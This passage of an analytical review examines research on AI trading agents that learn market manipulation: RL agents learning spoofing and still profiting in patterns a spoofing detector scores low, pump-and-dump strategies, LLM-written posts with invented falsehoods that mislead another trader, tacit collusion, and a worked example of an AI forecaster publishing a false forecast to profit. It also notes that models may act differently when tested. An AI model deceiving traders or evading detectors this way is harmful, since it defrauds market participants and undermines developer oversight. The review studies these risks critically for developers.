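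Byrd did not measure how far the price strayed from the stock's underlying value, so the experiment is better evidence that spoofing harms traders than that it makes prices less informative. The experiment also made spoofing easy for the agent to discover. The agent had only six actions to combine. Its orders reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, compared with at least 21 microseconds for the fast traders, so it could usually cancel a bid before anyone accepted it. The fast traders followed a fixed rule and could not learn to ignore bids that kept disappearing. But people do spoof real markets. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a $920 million settlement.

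### Training against a spoofing detector

Byrd then tried two ways of using the detector to stop the agent from learning to spoof. The first cuts the reward. When the agent closes a profitable position, its reward becomes

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

where r is the profit and Θ is the detector's score for the agent's last 20 actions. A gain of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 counts as only $100. Losses keep their full size, which avoids the problem that Sun and colleagues ran into when they multiplied both gains and losses by a quality score.

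The second method, which Byrd calls action reranking, leaves the reward unchanged and alters how the agent chooses actions. The detector gives a score, Θ, to the agent's recent history with each possible next action added. Byrd multiplies each action's estimated value by 1 − Θ, and the agent picks at random, favouring actions with higher results. This works as intended only for actions with a positive estimated value, because shrinking a negative value towards zero makes a suspicious action more likely to be chosen.

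| Agent | Detector score | Agent's mean daily profit ($) | Mean daily result of a fast trader ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted: can only buy, sell or do nothing | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unrestricted, bids of 2,500 shares | 0.755 (average over all bid sizes) | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Unrestricted, with rewards cut | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Unrestricted, with actions reranked | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

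The last column leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange, for which Byrd gives separate figures.

The fast traders' losses cast doubt on Byrd's conclusion that the agent stayed profitable without learning to spoof. Those losses fell by almost 90% but remained nearly 50 times as large as in the market with the restricted agent. The retrained agents also earned about 50 times as much as the restricted one. Some of that profit may be legitimate, since an agent that can wait for a better price should do better than one that must trade immediately. But the fast traders react to the order book, so losses this large suggest that the agents still profited from misleading bids, in patterns that the detector scored low.

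Byrd acknowledges that the method can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises, and the detector had learned from hand-written spoofers. An agent trained to earn profit minus a penalty for detection still gains from any profitable manipulation that the detector misses. Data on how many of the retrained agents' bids other traders accepted would help to show whether the agents still spoof, because a spoofer tries to avoid having its bids accepted.

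### Whether an agent can intend to spoof

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before execution, and CFTC guidance says that reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd infers that an agent that learned to spoof by accident may not be breaking the current rule. Byrd's agent chose to cancel using a table of expected rewards, which contained no plan made when it placed the bids, and its developer had asked only for profit. The developer's defence would presumably be weaker if they saw the pattern of cancelled bids and left the agent running.

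Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that regulators look for communication or intention because they doubt that people could coordinate a scheme otherwise, but that learning algorithms can reach the same result without them. Goldstein therefore thinks the rules may need to change for markets where algorithms trade. Intention might be easier to judge in a language model that reasons in words, since it could write down a plan to place orders and cancel them. Whether a false signal was intended makes no difference to information quality, because it misleads other traders equally either way.

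### Profit from the shape of price impact

Byrd's agent needed other traders to misread its orders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a market with no other traders to mislead. A formula moves the price after each trade:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + f(vₜ) + σξₜ,  with f(v) = θ · sign(v) · |v|^δ

Here Sₜ is the market price after step t, and vₜ is the amount the agent buys, which is negative if it sells. The term σξₜ is random noise, with σ setting its size. The function f gives the permanent price impact of a trade. Each trade also has a temporary impact, so the agent trades at Sₜ₋₁ + κvₜ and gets a worse price for a larger order. Tsaknaki and colleagues set θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003 and δ = 0.1. With δ this low, a trade ten times as large moves the price only 26% further.

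An agent can exploit this by buying in many small pieces, which together push the price up a long way, and then selling everything at once. For example, an agent might buy 0.1 units at each of 20 steps and sell all 2 units at step 21. The prices here ignore noise and are in ten-thousandths above the starting price. Each purchase raises the price by 0.79, so the 20 purchases raise it by 15.9. The agent pays 7.8 on average, because it makes many of its purchases before most of the rise. The temporary impact of its large sale lowers the sale price by 6.0, to 9.9. The agent gains about 2.0 per unit, or 4.1 in total.

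If permanent impact were proportional to trade size, with the same θ, the purchases would raise the price by only 2.0. The agent would sell at 4.0 below the starting price and lose 10.5 in total. A round trip like this also earns nothing against an LMSR market maker alone, because it buys contracts back for exactly what it charged.

In the profitable version, the price ends 14.8 above where it started, even though the agent knew nothing about the asset and has sold all its holdings. This error is smaller than the noise, which typically moves the price by about 20 per step even at the lowest volatility Tsaknaki and colleagues tested.

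Their agent received only the current price, its holdings and the time, not the formula. One neural network chose how much to trade, and a second estimated the resulting future reward to help train the first. The agent trained for 500 episodes of 21 steps each. At first it alternated between buying and selling, but eventually it bought throughout the first 20 steps and sold everything on the last.

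The table compares its average profit with four alternatives over 1,000 test simulations. Two use the true formula. The other two use the formula's correct form but estimate its parameters from sample trades, and their figures are averages over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure. Profits are in ten-thousandths. An asterisk marks a profit that is statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. This test applies only to the first two rows and the last.

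| Strategy | σ = 0.0020 | σ = 0.0030 | σ = 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pump and dump with two trade sizes, true formula | 13* | 14 | 32 |
| Best strategy from a numerical search, true formula | 23* | 25 | 48 |
| Formula estimated from 5,000 sample orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Formula estimated from 500 sample orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 episodes | 5* | 5* | 11 |

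The agent did much better than the method that estimated the formula from the same amount of data. It earned less than the strategies that used the true formula, but its profits varied less, so only its result passes the test at the middle volatility. At the highest volatility, no strategy made a detectable profit. A fixed strategy's expected profit doesn't depend on σ in this model, so the larger averages in the last column are probably noise. If the agent's true average there were also 5, Tsaknaki and colleagues would have needed nearly 30,000 simulations to detect it.

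Only the highest of the three volatility settings is realistic. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived it from Microsoft's share price in April 2018, and the other two are less than a fifth as large. The result therefore shows that an agent can find this kind of manipulation in an unusually quiet market. In a market as noisy as Microsoft's, the agent would struggle to tell whether a round trip made money through manipulation or by luck.

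It is also unclear how much the agent discovered for itself. The simulation forced it to end each episode with no holdings, so the final sale was compulsory. The published reward for each step is Sₜvₜ − κvₜ², which counts the value of a purchase as income. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that this is why the agent starts by buying. When they reversed the sign of the first term, so that the reward matched the actual cash flow, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. The two versions have the same expected profit in this model, but both immediately reward trading in one direction, so an agent could adopt the pattern without learning anything about the shape of the price impact.

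The size of the trades is better evidence of learning. The agent's purchases became smaller during training, and its average profit of 5 is close to the 5.1 that the formula allows for 20 equal purchases followed by one sale. Training the same agent with proportional impact, where any round trip loses money at these settings, would be a useful control. If the agent still bought for 20 steps and then sold, the reward formula would be the more likely explanation.

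The result matters to developers because a simulator whose price impact formula has the wrong shape creates false profits, just as one that leaves out price impact does. An agent can find these profits without knowing the formula.

### Posts that another trader reads

Agents can also influence prices without placing orders. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, connected a trading agent to a small Llama 3.2 language model that posted on a simulated social media feed. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and a sentiment score from −1 to 1. Byrd's system turned the score into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them to the language model along with the latest orders, and the model wrote a post expressing that sentiment. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio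 since its last action, and it had no information about what the sentiment score did.

The reader was a second trading program that acted about once a minute. It took a random sample of recent posts, used another language model to label each one positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the label with the most support. Most of the posts it saw came from a set of more than 500,000 that Byrd had generated from real order data. The market was a replay of five days of Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one exchange-traded fund, with the two programs' orders added.

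Byrd ran the two traders together 180 times with the agent unable to post and another 180 times with posting allowed. Posting raised the agent's average profit on seven of the nine securities. Across all nine, its average daily profit rose by about 50%, from $533 to $803. The other trader's average loss grew by 14%, from $17.30 to $19.75.

Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other trader with its posts and so move the price in its own favour. But the agent gained $270 a day, while the other trader lost only $2.45 more. The rest of the agent's gain must have come from the replayed orders, whose owners could not read or respond to the posts. This could have happened if the other trader's purchases moved the price and the agent then sold to replayed buy orders. A direct test would be to check whether the agent posted optimistically when it held shares and wanted to sell them.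 Another would be to replace its chosen sentiments with random ones and see whether the extra profit disappeared.

The $270 gain could also be due to chance. Its standard error is about $200 if the runs are treated as independent. The real uncertainty may be smaller, because both experiments used the same five days, and differences between those days may account for much of the variation between runs.

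Byrd also tested the agents on the same hour of data they had trained on. When the trading agent worked alone, it made more than $500 on average in that hour, but only $20 in a later half-hour of the same day. Most of its skill evidently came from memorising the training hour. These results don't show whether its use of posts would carry over to a new day. Byrd's conference paper *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025) returns to trading agents with language models attached.

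The posts contained falsehoods that the language model had not learned from a profit reward. One accused other traders of a pump and dump and described a sale of 10,000 shares that had not taken place. The trading agent controlled only how positive or negative the post was. The language model, which received no training in this experiment, invented details to fit the requested mood.

### Several manipulators, and stakes outside the market

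The experiments so far had one manipulator, but Goldstein describes joint work with Winston Dou and Yan Ji that simulates several agents manipulating a price together. The agents learn about changes in an asset's value before other traders do, and they use a version of Q-learning that plans ahead. When the value rises, they buy until the price is well above the new value. Other traders, who follow price trends, buy too. The agents then sell gradually, and the price returns to the true value. They coordinate without communicating. Agents with the simpler form of Q-learning did not show the same pattern.

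The agents in this case have accurate information, so their first purchases move the price towards the correct value. They make the price less accurate only by continuing to buy past that point. The price would mislead an observer who looked near its peak, but not one who looked early or late. Goldstein gives an example of such a price path but does not report how much the agents earned from it.

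Trend-followers seem to be an easy target. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly alters and selects strategies, found a pump and dump that exploited trend-followers. Again, the victims bought because the price had risen, regardless of why it had risen.

Goldstein is optimistic that such results apply outside the laboratory because an algorithm can't tell a simulated market from a real one, whereas people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. This argument is fair for Q-learning but less convincing for language models, some of which behave differently when a prompt suggests they are being tested. It also concerns only the manipulators, and the greater uncertainty is whether real traders would keep following the price.

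An agent can also manipulate a market at a loss if it has a larger stake elsewhere. Financial benchmarks, such as reference interest rates, determine the payments on many other contracts. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman point out in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* that parties with an incentive to manipulate a benchmark often generate the data behind it. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a market whose trades set a benchmark. One trader, the manipulator, held outside contracts that depended on the benchmark. The many other traders followed simple random rules, and the manipulator used either a rule of the same kind or a strategy learned by deep reinforcement learning.

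Manipulation reduced both the manipulator's profits in the market and the traders' combined gains from trading there. But the manipulator gained so much on its outside contracts that the traders' combined total, including those contracts, rose. People outside the market who held the opposite side of those contracts bore the losses. A developer would therefore discourage this strategy by counting only the agent's profits in the market, but encourage it by rewarding the agent for the value of its whole portfolio.

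### A forecaster that can trade and publish

All the learning agents in these experiments chose from a few actions or set one or two numbers, and they had to find manipulation by trial and error. A language model has already been trained on text about spoofing and pump-and-dump schemes, so it could try one deliberately. Liu and colleagues' model found more than half of their historical loopholes before any training on them. Byrd's spoofing experiment made the strategy easy to find, which seriously limits it as evidence about other simple agents, but this limitation matters less for language models because they could already have learned the strategy from text.

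The delay before an order arrives is a more important difference. Most language models decide too slowly to place and cancel orders as Byrd's spoofer did, although a model could write a faster program to do it. Publishing a misleading forecast doesn't require that speed.

Suppose the trader in the earlier LMSR example is an AI agent. It has bought contracts until the price matches its correct belief of 0.80, for an expected profit of $19.3. It then publishes a forecast of 95%, and readers who trust it buy until the price reaches 0.90. The agent sells 81.1 contracts back to the market maker for $69.3, which returns the price to 0.80. The agent values those contracts at $64.9, so its expected profit rises by $4.4, and its readers lose the same amount on average. If they had trusted it completely and pushed the price to 0.95, it could have gained about $14 in the same way.

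The final price in this example is as accurate as it would have been without the lie, so a developer who checked only closing prices would not notice a problem. But the published forecast is less accurate, with an expected Brier score of 0.18 instead of 0.16, and the price was wrong until the agent sold.

Whether training would reinforce the pump and dump depends on the reward formula. An agent that sold early at 0.90 earns $11.8 less than an honest one if the event happens and $69.3 more if it doesn't. A plain profit reward favours selling early on average. In a group divided evenly between the two strategies, the usual version of GRPO would discourage the pump and dump in this example, because it gives the frequent small loss as much weight as the rare large gain. This result depends on the numbers chosen and isn't a safeguard, since the same agent could use misleading forecasts in the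 opposite direction on events that are unlikely to happen.

The agent can learn to mislead readers only if they respond to what it publishes, and in a simulation their responses depend on how the designer programmed them. Byrd's sentiment trader weighted posts by how clearly they expressed a mood and kept no record of which sources had been right, so an agent could mislead it indefinitely. For a forecaster that publishes, the most important limitation is that these simulated readers don't adapt. Real readers would learn to discount a source that often misled them. They would also give more weight to a source with a good record, so an agent whose forecasts were mostly honest could profit more from an occasional false one.

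Some evidence suggests that people remain vulnerable to manipulation when they can adapt. In a 2025 laboratory study by Brian Kluger and Mehmet Saglam, summarised by the consultancy CRA, traders could send each other messages. Traders with private information who posted misleading messages to manipulate prices often succeeded, and they earned substantially more than other informed traders. Traders without private information also tried to deceive others but generally did not profit. The market became less efficient in both cases. If the same holds for AI agents, learning to forecast well would also make an agent better at profiting from false forecasts.

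A false forecast, taken alone, is harder to detect than a spoofed order. Byrd's detector could look for a recognisable sequence of bids, sales and cancellations, but a forecast of 95% for an event with an 80% chance could also be an honest mistake. If the agent publishes 95% and then sells at 90 cents, however, it is trading against its own forecast, and a developer who records both the forecast and the trade can see the contradiction without knowing the true probability.

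## Whether other traders correct a false price

Unlike the programs that lost money in those simulations, real traders can learn to distrust a manipulator. They can also profit by betting against a price they believe is false, so by this argument manipulation undermines itself by giving other traders a reason to correct the price. In the earlier LMSR example, a manipulator who pushes the price from the correct 0.80 to 0.90 loses $4.4 on average. A trader who knows the true probability can then sell contracts until the price is back at 0.80, and expects to earn exactly what the manipulator loses.

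### How a manipulator could improve prices

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. They take economist Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model of informed trading and add a trader who wants both to profit and to keep the price near some target. The other traders don't know the target, but they allow for any push they expect in one direction, so the average target has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can improve accuracy because it lets traders profit more from becoming informed.

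A simple version of Kyle's model illustrates this. One trader can pay to learn what a contract is worth. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price from the total of all orders without knowing whose they are. The informed trader's expected profit is

½ × s × n

where s is the standard deviation of the contract's value around its opening price, and n is the standard deviation of the uninformed orders. Suppose s is 10 cents and n is 1,000 contracts. Learning the value is then worth $50. If the research costs $80, nobody does it, and the price is typically wrong by 10 cents. Now a manipulator arrives whose unpredictable orders double n to 2,000. The research is worth $100, so the trader pays for it, and the typical error falls to about 7 cents.

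If the trader had already been informed, the manipulator would not have changed the typical error. With an informed trader, that error is about 7 cents in this model for any value of n, because the trader places larger orders when there is more noise to hide them. The improvement comes entirely from research that would have been unprofitable without the manipulator.

The result describes an average over many possible manipulators. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that a particular manipulator's purchase raises the price, given what everyone else is doing. But the known possibility of manipulation attracts informed traders, which improves prices on average. In the model, the market can't distinguish a manipulator from an insider with real information, so the price moves part of the way in response to either.

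Hanson and Oprea's assumptions, which a reader quoted on Overcoming Bias, include that traders have unlimited budgets and that there is a single manipulator whose strength of motive everyone knows. Real traders can run out of money before they correct a price, and they may not know whether a manipulator is present. Chen, Gao and colleagues studied the second problem in theory and found that if a trader might have a large enough stake outside the market, the others can no longer reliably infer from the trades what that trader knows.

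### Evidence from laboratories and elections

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the argument in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. People traded an asset of uncertain value, and each received a clue that ruled out one possible value, so the group had enough information to work out the actual value. In some sessions the experimenters paid half the traders extra if prices were higher. Those traders made higher offers, but the others adjusted the prices at which they would accept a trade, and prices remained as accurate as in the sessions without the extra payments.

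*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports an experiment with the opposite result. Well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to distort prices could make them uninformative and mislead people who relied on them for forecasts. Laboratory markets can therefore correct manipulation, but only if the manipulators have limited funds or care about their losses.

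The best-known field evidence comes from Rhode and Strumpf's *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006), which examined suspected attacks on election markets. On 15 October 2004, one investor's sales on the exchange TradeSports cut the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes. Five minutes after the attack began, its effect on the price was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. A month earlier, a burst of selling had lowered the price by 13 points in 14 minutes, and the effect lasted about 45 minutes after the selling stopped.

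Rhode and Strumpf calculate that the October seller would have lost more than 10% by buying the contracts back immediately. But the attack cost about $20,000 and was covered in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. If the seller wanted publicity, the attack may have succeeded even though other traders corrected the price almost at once.

In 2000, Rhode and Strumpf placed bets in randomly chosen directions on the Iowa Electronic Market. Their bets made up about 2% of all trading. Two of the Iowa markets depended on the same vote shares, so when Rhode and Strumpf bet in only one, they could use the other to estimate what the price would otherwise have been. Prices typically recovered within hours. Rhode and Strumpf also studied New York's election betting markets, where party operatives bet openly between 1880 and 1944. Prices there took longer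 to recover, returning close to their earlier levels within days of alleged attacks.

### Price errors that lasted two months

Presidential elections attract many traders, and polls give those traders an independent estimate to compare with the price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested a much wider range of questions on Manifold, where people bet a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" contracts in the first group to raise each market's price by five percentage points, bought "no" contracts in the second to lower it by five points, and did nothing in the third. They then compared the average prices of the "yes" and "no" groups.

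| Time after the trades | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups (percentage points) | Share of the original gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10.0 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Some markets corrected false prices more fully than others. Where someone had traded in the previous 24 hours, 51% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 19% in other markets. The figure was 47% for questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and 23% for the rest. It was 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in smaller ones. Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the gap closed within a week.

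Rasooly and Rozzi explain the lasting effect with a model in which traders learn from the price. A trader who started with the belief π and sees the price p adopts the new belief

π′ = λp + (1 − λ)π

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the trader relies on the price. If λ is 0, traders keep their own beliefs and bet against the change. In a simulation with 11 such traders, they reversed about 40% of a five-point push before they had bet as much as they were willing to risk. If λ is 1, everyone adopts the false price as their own estimate, so nobody corrects it. A question's presence on Metaculus should lower λ, because it gives traders a second estimate.

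The reward for correcting these prices was also tiny. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than $2 to move by five percentage points. If a $2 purchase raised a contract's price from a correct 50% to 55%, a trader who restored the price could expect to gain about 10 cents under Manifold's pricing formula. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on a reward that is worth pursuing, so the experiment is weak evidence against it in larger markets. However, Rasooly and Rozzi expect, without having tested it, that a push of the same size would last longer in a large market because it would be more expensive to undo and would look more like real information.

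The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, this time moving prices by four points. The trades cost $15.72 on average. The gap narrowed faster than in the play-money markets but remained throughout the six days for which they had complete data. When they compared only markets with recent trading, 43% of the gap closed in the dollar markets and 51% in the play-money ones, so the experiment does not clearly show that real money made traders better at correcting prices.

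After 60 days, the trades had left each group's prices about 2.8 points off. An error of this size would barely change accuracy scores. Moving a correct price by d raises its expected Brier score by d², which in this case is only 0.0008. The error would still matter to someone whose decision depended on whether the price was above or below a particular level.

The size of the push may help explain why these errors lasted for months while the TradeSports crash lasted for minutes. A fall from 54 to 10 without news is obviously suspicious and offers a large profit to anyone who buys. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effects of their own trades lasted partly because the resulting prices still looked plausible.

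### How much money a manipulator needs

A trader with enough money can hold a price away from its correct level without persuading anyone. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale", a trader with a much larger budget who always overvalued the contract. In a simplified version of their model, each trader's order is proportional to their budget and to the difference between their estimate and the price. The price settles where purchases equal sales:

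(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0, and therefore m − η = ρ(W − η)

Here m is the price, η is the true value, W is the whale's valuation and ρ is the whale's share of all the money in the market. The price error (m − η) is the whale's share of the money (ρ) multiplied by the error in the whale's valuation (W − η).

Smart and colleagues report that a whale, meaning a trader with a large share of the money in a market, needed about 40% of that money to cause a meaningful error in the price. This whale valued a contract worth about 50 cents at 60 cents, so even 40% of the money produced an error of only 4 cents. By the same formula, a whale with 10% of the money who would buy at any price up to $1 would cause an error of 5 cents. A manipulator who cared mainly about the price would have little reason to stop buying at 60 cents, so they would need less than 40% of the money.

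The other traders' expertise, meaning how clearly they could see the true value, affected the price's random errors but not how far the whale pushed the price on average. Well-informed traders earned more when a whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea would predict. But the number of traders and the amount of money in the simulation were fixed, so these profits could not attract new traders. The simulation therefore leaves out the main way Hanson and Oprea expect a manipulator to improve prices.

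Stubborn traders, who gave more weight to their own previous estimates, took longer to remove an error. Herding traders gave weight to the current price. When the whale held 30% of the money, weak or moderate herding had little effect on how quickly the price recovered. When traders relied entirely on the price, it recovered more slowly and oscillated. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, even moderate learning from the price makes a false price last longer. The results probably differ because Smart and colleagues' traders receive new evidence about the true value at every step, while Rasooly and Rozzi's traders never do.

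### Two large bets on presidential elections

An observer who sees a large trade usually can't tell whether it is manipulation. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) analysed every transaction in Intrade's market on the 2012 US presidential election. The data identified accounts by number, not name. One account placed more than a third of all bets on Mitt Romney to win. It kept such large offers in the order book that Intrade's price stayed almost still for hours on election day, while prices on Betfair, a rival exchange, moved sharply. The offers disappeared just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, and Intrade's price immediately moved to match Betfair's. An account that is evidently the same one lost $6,882,186.

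Rothschild and Sethi infer that the trader was probably trying to make Romney look stronger, to help his campaign with fundraising, morale or turnout. The price gap with Betfair supports this inference, because someone who simply believed in Romney's chances could have bet on him more cheaply there, if they had access to it. The one-sided betting is weaker evidence, since 87% of traders in the market never changed sides. The timing is ambiguous, because a sincere supporter might also have stopped buying as the results came in.

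In 2024 a trader used several accounts to build a very large position on Donald Trump at Polymarket. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, cite a report of more than $30 million, and Smart and colleagues give $45 million. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5% over the last month of the campaign, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. Sethi suggested to the *Wall Street Journal* that manipulation was the likely cause of Polymarket's high prices, but he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

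The outcome of the election doesn't settle the question either. Trump won, so Polymarket had a better average Brier score than Kalshi over that month, 0.166 against 0.185. If he had lost, constant forecasts at the exchanges' average prices would have scored about 0.354 for Polymarket and 0.326 for Kalshi, so Kalshi would have looked better. The trader would also have looked much like the Romney buyer, with a huge one-sided position, a price above those on other exchanges, and a loss of millions.

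The developer of an AI agent can compare the agent's trades with its recorded forecasts and other holdings, and so learn more than these observers could.

### Which manipulation a profit reward would reinforce

A reward equal to trading profit should discourage an agent from doing what Rothschild and Sethi think the Romney buyer did, because the agent would lose money on average whenever it pushed a price past its own estimate. It would need a motive outside the market, which a developer could supply by accident. For example, Levy rewarded models for forecasts close to the market price. If such a model could also trade, it could raise its score by moving the price towards its forecast.

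A false price can last for months without earning the manipulator anything. Suppose an agent had made one of Rasooly and Rozzi's purchases, raising a price from 50% to 55% and paying about 52.5 cents per contract on average. If the price had then reversed by the average amount, it would have been about 53.7% a week later. Selling the contracts would have pushed it down by about five points, so the agent would have received roughly 51.2 cents for each and lost a little over a cent. To make a profit, the agent needs other traders to push the price up further after it buys, and it then has to sell to them.

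Some simulated agents learned to profit from a pump and dump because the other traders followed trends. Rasooly and Rozzi's trades did not attract enough followers on average. They suggest that comments might also shift prices, and that a manipulator could do better with repeated trades of different sizes, but they tested neither. An agent that can publish forecasts as well as trade could try both. Other traders may also correct a false price too late if the manipulator needs it only at settlement.

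Profit training could also produce agents that correct other people's manipulation. In the Kyle example, a human researcher would ignore a $50 opportunity that cost $80 to investigate, but an AI agent might investigate it for a few cents, so many more errors would be worth correcting. However, automated traders already did much of the trading on Manifold, and many of them looked for mispriced contracts. The price errors Rasooly and Rozzi created there still lasted for two months.

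### When most traders use similar models

Traders can correct a false price only if some of them know it is wrong. This is less likely if most of them are copies of one language model. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, the copies tended to make the same mistakes. Given their error rate of about 30% and correlation of 0.70, when one copy was wrong, a second would also be wrong about 79% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70), compared with 30% if their errors were independent. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% when the number of copies was increased from five to 40.

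Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to give the kinds of answers that human or AI judges prefer. In their comparison of Tulu 3 models, the correlation rose from 0.56 before this training to 0.80 after it in the model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. Traders built on different companies' models had a correlation of about 0.40, which, at the same error rate, lowers the chance that a second trader shares the first one's mistake from 79% to 58%. Assigning ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

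Begin and colleagues also tested markets in which some agents had instructions to bet against the truth. When eight of the ten agents had these instructions, the market was right 55.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.2% when the hostile agents also had a rule to skip a trade if the market already strongly favoured the other answer. Begin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the rising cost of moving an LMSR price deters manipulators. But the hostile agents skipped trades because they were told to, not because they had learned from losing money, and a manipulator with a large enough outside stake would ignore the cost. The honest agents were also overconfident, which made their consensus unusually expensive to overturn, and Begin and colleagues accept that the result is an upper limit.

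Agreement among traders can also protect a price from manipulation. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, the markets that resisted it best were those where all traders started with the same belief. Copies of one model should likewise reverse a manipulator's trades quickly if those trades move the price away from the copies' shared estimate. But they would also reverse the trades of someone who knew the estimate was wrong. Smart and colleagues' formula applies to a group with a shared error just as it does to one large trader. If copies of a model hold 80% of the money and all overestimate an event's probability by 20 points, the price will be 16 points too high, even if no single account is large.

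An informed agent rewarded for profit would gain by betting against such an error, and its bets would improve the price as far as its budget allowed. A manipulator that could cause the error would gain more. For example, it might buy contracts and then publish a false report that every copy misread in the same way. The copies would buy together, and the manipulator could sell to them while few traders recognised that the price was wrong. None of these studies tested such an attack, but it would meet the condition for profitable manipulation, because the other traders would follow the manipulator instead of correcting the price.

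## Earning more by revealing less: delay, bluffing and tacit collusion

An agent can leave prices less informative without moving them in the wrong direction. It can wait to trade on accurate information until doing so earns more, or trade so cautiously that the price only partly reflects that information. Hanson's result that honest trading is the most profitable covers only a single trade. An agent that can trade again also has to decide when to reveal what it knows.

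### When trading first pays

In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) worked out when such traders should still be honest. The paper combines and extends two conference papers, one of them by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami (2008). In the model, traders take turns in an LMSR market, and each has a private clue about the outcome. Everyone knows how likely each combination of clues is, but not which clues the others hold. The best strategy depends on how the clues relate to each other.

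Suppose a factory has made a batch of products from either good or poor materials. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good, and a 10% chance if they are poor. Each buyer knows only whether their own product broke. These clues overlap for someone who doesn't know the quality of the materials, because it affects every product's chance of breaking. Once the quality is known, one buyer's experience reveals nothing more about another's, so the clues are independent given the outcome, which here is the quality of the materials.

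Trading early earns more when clues overlap. Suppose Alice and Bob trade in an LMSR market with b = 100 and a starting price of 0.50, and each has a clue that is right 80% of the time. If Alice trades first, she moves the price to 0.80 or 0.20 and expects to earn $19.3, as in the earlier LMSR example. Bob infers her clue from her trade. If his own clue agrees with hers, he moves the price to 0.94 or 0.06. Otherwise he moves it back to 0.50. He expects to earn only $12.6, because the price already reflects part of what he knows.

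Alice might still hope to gain by hiding her clue, letting Bob trade, and then trading again. But once the final price reflects both clues, the two traders' combined expected profit is fixed, here at $31.9. Alice can raise her share only by lowering Bob's. Chen and colleagues show that Bob's expected profit is

b × [ H(Bob's clue | Alice's trade) − H(Bob's clue | outcome) ]

where H(X | Y) is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain X remains to someone who knows Y. Alice's trade affects only the first term. An honest trade reveals her whole clue, which makes Bob's clue as predictable as she can make it and so leaves him the least to earn.

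Immediate honest trading is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can gain by being the only one to change strategy. It is also the only equilibrium if every clue changes its owner's belief and different clues lead to different beliefs. Chen and colleagues prove this for any number of traders, and for markets with a fixed or unlimited number of rounds.

### When waiting or bluffing pays

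The result reverses when the clues are independent of each other before anyone knows the outcome. This happens when the clues jointly determine the outcome instead of reflecting it, as votes determine an election. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a contract pays $1 if two coins both land heads. Alice has seen one coin and Bob the other. If the coins are fair, the opening price is $0.25.

Suppose Alice and Bob may each trade once, and Alice chooses who goes first. If she goes first with heads, she moves the price to 0.50 and expects to earn $14.4. If she goes first with tails, she sells until the price is almost 0 and earns $28.8. If she lets Bob go first, she expects to earn $34.7 whether she has heads or tails. Bob's trade reveals his coin, and if he has heads, her coin determines the outcome.

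| Clues | Expected profit of whoever trades first ($) | Expected profit of whoever trades second ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Two clues about the same fact, each 80% reliable | 19.3 | 12.6 |
| Two coins that must both land heads | 21.6 | 34.7 |

The coins are complementary, meaning that knowing one is worth more to someone who also knows the other. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) identifies this property as the source of the incentive to bluff. Bob has the same reason to wait as Alice. When traders with independent clues can keep trading indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all their information within a finite number of trades. Chen and colleagues suggest reducing the rewards for later trades to weaken the incentive to delay.

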